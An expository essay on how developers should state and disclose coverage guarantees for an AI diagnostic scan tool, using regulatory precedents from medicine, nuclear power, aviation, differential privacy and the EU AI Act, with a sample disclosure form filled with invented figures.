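Medical regulators tie a performance claim to a stated use. A manufacturer that wants to sell a diagnostic device in the United States tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what the device is for, which patients it will be used on and who will operate it. The evidence has to support that use. A tool validated on adults referred to hospital with symptoms has no demonstrated accuracy for healthy children in a screening programme, even if the software can process their scans.

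In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the FDA advises manufacturers of AI-enabled devices to test on data kept separate from development, to use patients who represent the intended population, and to report results for relevant subgroups with their uncertainty. Data from several hospitals help show whether performance depends on local equipment or practice. Labelling should describe to users how the device performed, what data the manufacturer used and the device's known limitations. The recommendations also cover monitoring after release. Guidance of this kind is not legally binding, though manufacturers have strong reasons to follow it.

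Restricting a device's intended use states the assumption about patients but doesn't enforce it. American doctors are generally allowed to use a legally sold device for other purposes, and a hospital may not notice that its patients have gradually come to differ from those in the study. A validation study with thousands of patients from three hospitals still has only three examples of how hospitals differ, and the same limit applies to calibration data.

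Updating the software creates another problem, because the FDA reviewed only the earlier version. Manufacturers can ask the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA issued separate final guidance on these plans in December 2024.

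For the scan tool, such a plan might allow the vendor to run the model at lower numerical precision after computing a new threshold at that precision. The vendor would test the new version on another 400 cases and release it only if it missed at most 50. As in the earlier audit of 400 cases, a version with 85% coverage would pass only about 9% of the time. The plan would also have to limit the number of attempts, because otherwise the vendor could repeat the test until the version passed.

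### Which of these practices suit coverage guarantees

The five main practices deal with doubtful assumptions in different ways, and each has a counterpart for a coverage claim.

| Practice | Example | Counterpart for the scan tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the claim | British nuclear regulation | Give no credit for a miss rate lower than local evidence supports | One cap may not suit every system |
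| Call the number notional | European structural codes | Treat 90% as a design setting and compare list lengths | People may still read it as a measured rate |
| Test sensitivity | American nuclear regulation | Recalculate coverage for other mixes of patients, labels and settings | It covers only the alternatives someone lists |
| Restrict use | Medical devices | Permit only the patients, software version and settings that calibration represents | Use can drift outside the limits unnoticed |
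| Require a second line of defence | Aircraft and reactors | Add a check that does not depend on the list | A shared cause can defeat both |

Sensitivity testing and restricted use suit coverage best, because they address exchangeability directly and are cheap for a clinic to adopt. A cap on the credit given to a claim matters mainly when the claimed miss rate is very low. If a clinic has checked 300 random diagnoses and found no misses, it has support for a miss rate of 1%, so it should give no extra credit to a vendor who claims 0.01%. The cap would rarely make a difference for a tool with a 10% target.

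A second check helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If the tool and a doctor working alone would each miss 10% of diagnoses, both would miss the same diagnosis 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 10% of the time if both fail on the same faint tumours. Having the doctor record an opinion before seeing the tool's list removes one source of dependence, but both still rely on the same scan. A blood test uses different information, which makes it more like the reactor's backup without computers.

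Aviation's approach to hidden failures can also be applied to coverage guarantees. A latent failure is one that goes unnoticed when it happens, such as a dead backup pump. One way to satisfy the FAA is to limit how long the failure can remain hidden, so that its rate multiplied by that time is at most 1/1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check every 100 hours. For the scan tool, an unnoticed change of settings that ruins coverage is also a latent failure. If it happens once every two years and an audit finds it within three months, the product is 0.5 × 0.25, or one in eight. An automatic daily check of the settings would reduce it to about one in 700, but no comparable check exists for a change in how a disease looks.

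The analogy is weakest where the older fields depend on stable physical facts. A steel bolt has much the same strength from one hospital to another, so engineers can reuse decades of data about bolts. The tool's miss rate depends on the combination of software, patients and working habits, any of which may differ at the next site. Aircraft makers can also learn from rare failures because a crash is obvious and investigators recover detailed recordings, whereas a clinic may never learn of a miss.

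## What to disclose beside a coverage figure

A clinic that wants to restrict the scan tool to tested conditions, or recalculate its coverage for a different mix of patients, needs facts that only the developers have. If the developers publish only the coverage percentage, the clinic has to guess them.

Suppose the vendor advertises the tool as "guaranteed 90% accurate for every patient". "Guaranteed" omits the assumption that new patients are exchangeable with the calibration cases. The developers chose 90% as a target level, though most readers would take it for a test result. "Accurate" suggests that the tool gives one answer, but it gives a list that may include several wrong diagnoses beside the right one. "For every patient" suggests that the guarantee applies to each individual, but it holds only on average across patients.

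### A disclosure form

A developer could fill in the form below, and a reviewer with access to the test records could check each entry.

| Item | What the developer states | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event covered | What counts as one case, as the correct answer and as a success | A covered patient is a safe patient |
| Target and measured coverage | Both figures, with the number of test cases and an interval | The target is a test result |
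| Calibration cases | Number of cases, patients and sites, with source and dates | Ten cases support a claim as well as 1,000 do |
| What the average runs over | The patients, and whether the figure also averages over calibration sets | 90% is each patient's own chance |
| Worst groups and labels | Coverage and number of cases for every group examined | The misses fall evenly on everyone |
| Size of the lists | Average length, and the share that are empty or too long to help | High coverage means a precise tool |
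| Version and settings | Model version, numerical precision, temperature and inputs | The figure holds however a clinic runs the tool |
| Assumptions | Each assumption, with the evidence for it or "not checked" | The guarantee has no conditions |
| Plausible violations | Coverage with other patients, labels or settings | Coverage will be the same at a new site |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | Size and timing of audits, and the result that ends the claim | A figure that was true at launch stays true |

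A reviewer who knows the number of calibration cases can use the Beta distribution described earlier to work out how far the tool's coverage may be from the target. Developers should report the number of patients as well as scans, because repeated scans of one patient may add little certainty.

The worst group's coverage can mislead, because the lowest of many results tends to look bad by chance. If a tool covers exactly 90% of patients in each of 20 groups and the developers test 50 patients from each, the worst group will typically show coverage of about 82%. A reader who sees only that number will suspect a problem that doesn't exist. Developers can also hide a real problem by choosing the groups after they have seen the results. They should name the groups before the test and publish every group's result with its number of cases.

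Some of the groups should be defined by the tool's output. Analysts can group cases by the number of diagnoses listed, which would expose a tool whose one-diagnosis lists are often wrong. Braun and colleagues call this measure size-stratified coverage. They also say that the field still has no robust, general-purpose measure of uneven coverage. A developer can therefore report coverage for the groups that matter most to users, but can't certify that no other group has a problem.

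Reviewers need to accept "not checked" as an entry in the assumptions row. If they treat it as a failure, developers will write something vague instead, and readers will no longer know which assumptions are unchecked. The conditions for withdrawing the claim should be specific enough for an outsider to apply, such as "33 misses among 200 randomly chosen patients." A promise to act "if performance deteriorates" leaves the decision with the vendor.

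### The scan tool's claim, rewritten

Suppose the developers tested the tool on 1,000 more patients from the hospital that supplied the calibration cases. All the numbers in this example are invented. The vendor could replace the advertisement with this statement:

> In a test on 1,000 adults at Hospital A, the tool's list included the confirmed diagnosis for 896 (about 90%). It did so for only 45 of the 60 patients with tumour type B. When the list had a single diagnosis, that diagnosis was right 85% of the time. These rates are averages, not any one patient's chance, and nobody has tested the tool at other hospitals.

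The completed form would go with it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event covered | The list for one scan includes the diagnosis that a biopsy or two specialists later confirmed. The order of the list and the treatment don't count. |
| Target and measured coverage | Target 90%. Measured 896 of 1,000, or 89.6% (95% interval 87.5% to 91.4%). |
| Calibration cases | 999 scans of 999 adults at Hospital A, January 2023 to June 2025. |
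| What the average runs over | The 90% target averages over patients like these and over possible calibration sets. For the calibration set in use, coverage is at least 88% with 95% confidence. |
| Worst groups and labels | Patients under 25: 32 of 40 (80%), the lowest of 12 groups. Tumour type B: 45 of 60 (75%), the lowest of 20 diagnoses. One-diagnosis lists: 442 of 520 (85%). Full results attached. |
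| Size of the lists | 2.3 of 20 diagnoses on average. No list was empty, and 1% had ten or more diagnoses. |
| Version and settings | Version 3.2, 16-bit precision, temperature 1, scan only, without the referral letter. |
| Assumptions | New patients are exchangeable with the calibration cases: tested at Hospital A, not checked elsewhere. Confirmed diagnoses are right: a review of 100 found two errors. |
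| Plausible violations | 60% hard scans instead of 20%: 80% (calculated). 8-bit precision: 86% (measured). Temperature 0.5: 78% (measured). |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | The clinic labels 200 random patients every quarter. At 28 to 32 misses, it labels 200 more. At 33 misses, or after any change of version or settings, the vendor withdraws the claim until it has recalibrated the tool. |

A reviewer can check much of this with arithmetic. The tool's lists were right for 896 of 1,000 scans. If 442 of the 520 one-diagnosis lists were right, then so were 454 of the other 480, or about 95%, so the longer lists raise the average. The reviewer can also calculate the 80% coverage for a clinic with more hard scans from the attached results, in which the tool covered 94.5% of easy scans (756 of 800) and 70% of hard ones (140 of 200).

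Readers can also use the case counts to judge which bad results to take seriously. If true coverage were 90% everywhere, the chance that at least one of 12 separate groups of 40 patients had observed coverage of 80% or less would be about 40%. The result for patients under 25 is therefore a reason to collect more cases. For 20 diagnoses with 60 patients each, the chance that any had observed coverage of 75% or less would be under 2%, so the tool very probably misses tumour type B too often. The short statement therefore mentions the tumour and leaves out the age group, though a clinic for young adults would reasonably want both.

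### What researchers have proposed

Kladny and colleagues, whose experiment with small calibration sets appeared earlier, call for "communication standards and reporting practices" that make explicit what people can expect from a deployed conformal tool. They don't draft a standard, but they point to FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare that requires models to provide calibrated uncertainty outputs. A vendor could offer prediction sets to satisfy that requirement without disclosing how many calibration cases they are based on.

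Doula and Mühlhäuser are more specific. After finding that mismatched settings could greatly reduce a language model's coverage, they propose that anyone who evaluates conformal prediction on such models should

- state whether the deployed settings will be fixed and known, a stable mixture, or unknown when the model runs;
- report how coverage changes when the calibration and deployment settings differ;
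- include a method suited to unknown settings, such as the largest of several thresholds, if nobody can know the settings in advance.

Developers can follow this proposal with little extra work by rerunning the same labelled cases under other settings. It would also have exposed failures that an average hides. With precision fixed and results averaged over four deployment temperatures, worst-case coverage on the text-classification benchmark ranged from 22% for one model to 89% for another. But the proposal addresses only how the model runs, and a clinic also needs to know what happens when its patients change.

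Coverage measured on one group of patients may not hold for another. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports coverage, average set size and the share of one-label sets for five models of chronic kidney disease risk on two datasets. With a 90% target, four of the models covered 92% to 98% of the test cases in the first dataset, but all five covered only 21% to 25% of cases in hospital records from another source. A clinic that saw only the first results would have had no warning of this drop.

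The fifth model, a logistic regression, covered only 80% of cases even in the first dataset. The paper attributes this to the model's poorly calibrated probabilities, but a poor model normally gives longer lists, not lower coverage. Chance in a small sample or a flaw in the calibration is a more likely cause. Readers need the case counts to tell these two apart.

Formal results about AI safety raise the same problem of stating limits, and one recent paper handles it well. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system that would predict events without pursuing goals of its own. They prove that, under stated conditions,

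P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error under the random starting distribution, and C limits how much training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a million for R and 100 for C, the bound would be one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality but only argue that R and C are small, so their case for a small bound depends on that argument.

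The paper's introduction has separate paragraphs on what it establishes, what it does not establish, and its key assumptions. The paper excludes deliberate misuse, interactions among several predictors, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also leaves open whether the training data contain enough information to recognize the relevant dangers. These exclusions are useful because each is specific enough to compare with a planned use. For example, someone who wants to run several predictors together can see that the result doesn't apply.

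LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, titled its public announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The headline presents as fact what the paper supports only under certain conditions. People who repeat a headline rarely repeat the conditions in the paper, so even the shortest version of the claim has to include the most important one.

### Differential privacy as a precedent

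Organizations that publish statistics about people have faced this problem with another mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy is a way of adding random noise to results so that they reveal little about whether any one person's data were included. For every set of possible results S,

P(result in S with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without your data) + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much your data can change the chance of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With δ = 0, an ε of 0.1 means that your participation can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit at all.

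People tend to treat ε in differential privacy as the whole guarantee, as they do with a coverage percentage. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) points out that the protection also depends on other choices, including where in the system noise is added and what counts as one unit of data. If a hospital promises ε = 0.1 for each scan, a patient with 20 scans is only guaranteed ε = 2. That patient's data could then change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to 7.4, instead of 1.11 for a single scan. A coverage figure for scans can mislead similarly when many scans come from the same patient.

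In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology finalized guidelines for evaluating privacy claims. Its example of a claim that needs scrutiny is a vendor's guarantee that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the database. Differential privacy promises less. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023 draft) describes the promise as an analysis having about the same outcome whether or not you contribute your data.

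The guidelines describe "privacy hazards", common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. Several problems the draft describes have close counterparts for coverage.

| Problem with a privacy guarantee | Counterpart for the scan tool |
|---|---|
| Two guarantees with the same ε may differ in δ or in the unit of data, so nobody can compare them directly | Two tools with 90% coverage may differ in what counts as a case or a success |
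| A breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee | A change of settings removes the basis for the guarantee |
| Programmers can easily make mistakes when they implement the method | The vendor may reuse training cases for calibration |
| Added noise can create or magnify bias | The misses may fall mainly on one group |

Near and Darais wanted the guidelines to be a first step towards a standard that would prescribe settings or solutions for every hazard, so that others could certify systems against it. Guidelines for coverage claims could also lead to a standard, though certification would be harder. An auditor can often tell from a system's design how much noise it adds, but has to collect labelled cases to find out whether a clinic's patients resemble the calibration cases.

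Privacy researchers have also tried to collect disclosures in a public registry. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, who proposed an "Epsilon Registry" in 2019 so that organizations could learn from one another's choices. In the draft report, NIST and its collaborators hope that a registry will help the industry agree on good practice, let regulators judge new systems in context and give companies a reason to publish. A public registry opened in 2025, according to OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025), and NIST has proposed hosting it.

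Before that, the best substitute was *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a web page that the privacy blogger Ted maintains as a volunteer. Its main list includes only projects that have published their parameters and unit of data. Projects that mention differential privacy without publishing these appear at the end. A similar list of medical tools would show buyers which vendors disclose their calibration data, but not whether the disclosures are true.

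### Experiments on explaining epsilon

People who contribute data to systems that use differential privacy are rarely mathematicians, so researchers have tested how to explain the privacy guarantee to them. In *"I need a better description"*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) surveyed 2,424 people about which information leaks they expected differential privacy to prevent. The researchers based their descriptions of the method on ones that companies and other organizations were using. The descriptions changed what people expected, and some of them led people to expect protection that a particular system might not provide.

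In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara and others (2023) tested ways of explaining ε itself. In a survey experiment, 963 people read about a situation in which they could share personal data. Some saw the odds, as text or with a picture, that others would learn something about them if they did or didn't share. Others saw examples of the noisy results, or a standard description that said little about ε. People understood the risk better with the odds than with the examples or the standard description. They were also less willing to share when the protection was weaker.

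This is good evidence that ordinary readers can use a probabilistic guarantee when someone translates its parameter into consequences for them. It supports writing "896 of 1,000 patients" instead of "1 − α = 0.9". The evidence is indirect, though, because these people were deciding whether to share data. A doctor reading a list of diagnoses has to combine the percentage with what else she knows about the patient, and a clear sentence about averages may not be enough to help her do that.

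### What European law and existing standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires part of this disclosure for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that covers many uses affecting health, safety or basic rights. Under Article 15, the instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 also requires them to describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy, planned changes to the system and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people.

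Neither article mentions coverage guarantees, so a vendor would have to decide whether to declare coverage, the accuracy of the top diagnosis or both. A hospital could learn very little about accuracy from "90% coverage" alone. The duty to disclose foreseeable circumstances could be more useful, because a vendor who has measured 78% coverage at a lower temperature would find it hard to justify omitting that result. The duty is less useful if the vendor never ran the test, unless regulators treat the risk as foreseeable anyway. The required disclosures don't explicitly include the number of calibration cases or the average length of the diagnosis lists.

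The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Medical devices belonged to the second group when the EU adopted the act.

Two older international standards deal with parts of a coverage claim. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which laboratories use, recommends that anyone reporting a measurement with an interval define what they measured, give the approximate level of confidence and explain how they determined that level. ISO 16269-6 covers statistical tolerance intervals and includes methods for unknown distributions. These intervals contain at least a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. The entry "at least 88% with 95% confidence" in the scan tool's form is a claim of this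 type about nonconformity scores.

Developers could borrow established wording from tolerance intervals to explain what a coverage figure means when it comes from a single calibration set. But tolerance intervals require a random sample from the population of interest, and they can't show whether a new clinic's patients belong to that population.

### Will disclosure change anything?

Many readers skip everything below the headline. In *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network whose terms included giving up their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed such clauses. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool has much more reason to read the documents, but the doctors who use the tool every day may have as little time as the people in the experiment.

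The usual reply is to layer the information, with a short statement on top and the details underneath. The evidence for this is mixed. McDonald and others (2009) had 749 internet users answer questions about privacy policies in different formats. People answered faster with layered policies than with ordinary text, but less accurately. A short layer can evidently make readers stop too early, so it has to contain whatever would change their decision. This is why the scan tool's short statement includes tumour type B and the untested hospitals.

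A short table of numbers helped people choose the more effective of two heartburn drugs in a randomized trial by Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009). Of those who saw advertisements with a one-page "drug facts box" of benefits and harms, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual summary. A similar box for the scan tool might help if it gave both coverage and list length. But the trial compared two products on the same outcomes, and coverage figures are rarely comparable in this way until vendors agree on the event, the target level and the test cases.

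Vendors also gain from short claims. If one company advertises "90% guaranteed" and its competitor discloses 75% coverage for a dangerous tumour, a hurried buyer may choose the first, even if its tool is worse and the company never measured its coverage for that tumour. Voluntary disclosure then penalizes the more careful company. Requiring every vendor to complete the same disclosure form removes this penalty, provided that somebody checks the entries.

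Who pays for the checks matters a lot. Duflo and others (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true values were often higher. In a two-year experiment, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and sometimes had their work rechecked by others. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. This is strong evidence for independent checks in general, and it suggests that the hospital or a regulator should choose the cases used to audit a coverage claim and the people who label them.

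A long form can also hide the assumption that matters most. In a ten-row table, the untested assumption that new patients are exchangeable with earlier ones takes up no more space than the image settings. Developers can sort the assumptions by how much coverage would change if each were false, as nuclear analysts do to identify key assumptions. For the scan tool, coverage would fall by ten percentage points at a clinic with mostly hard scans, while a 2% error rate in the confirmed diagnoses could reduce true coverage by at most two points. The patient mix should therefore rank above diagnostic errors. An assumption whose effect nobody has measured should rank above both, because the loss may be larger than either.

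Regulators or journals could also restrict the word "guarantee" to statements that include their conditions in the same sentence. "If new patients are exchangeable with the calibration cases, at least 90% of lists will include the confirmed diagnosis on average" would qualify, but "guaranteed 90% coverage" would not. In the privacy surveys, the way a guarantee was described affected what people expected from it. The surveys did not test a rule about a single word, and vendors might switch to "certified" or "proven", which would mislead people just as easily.
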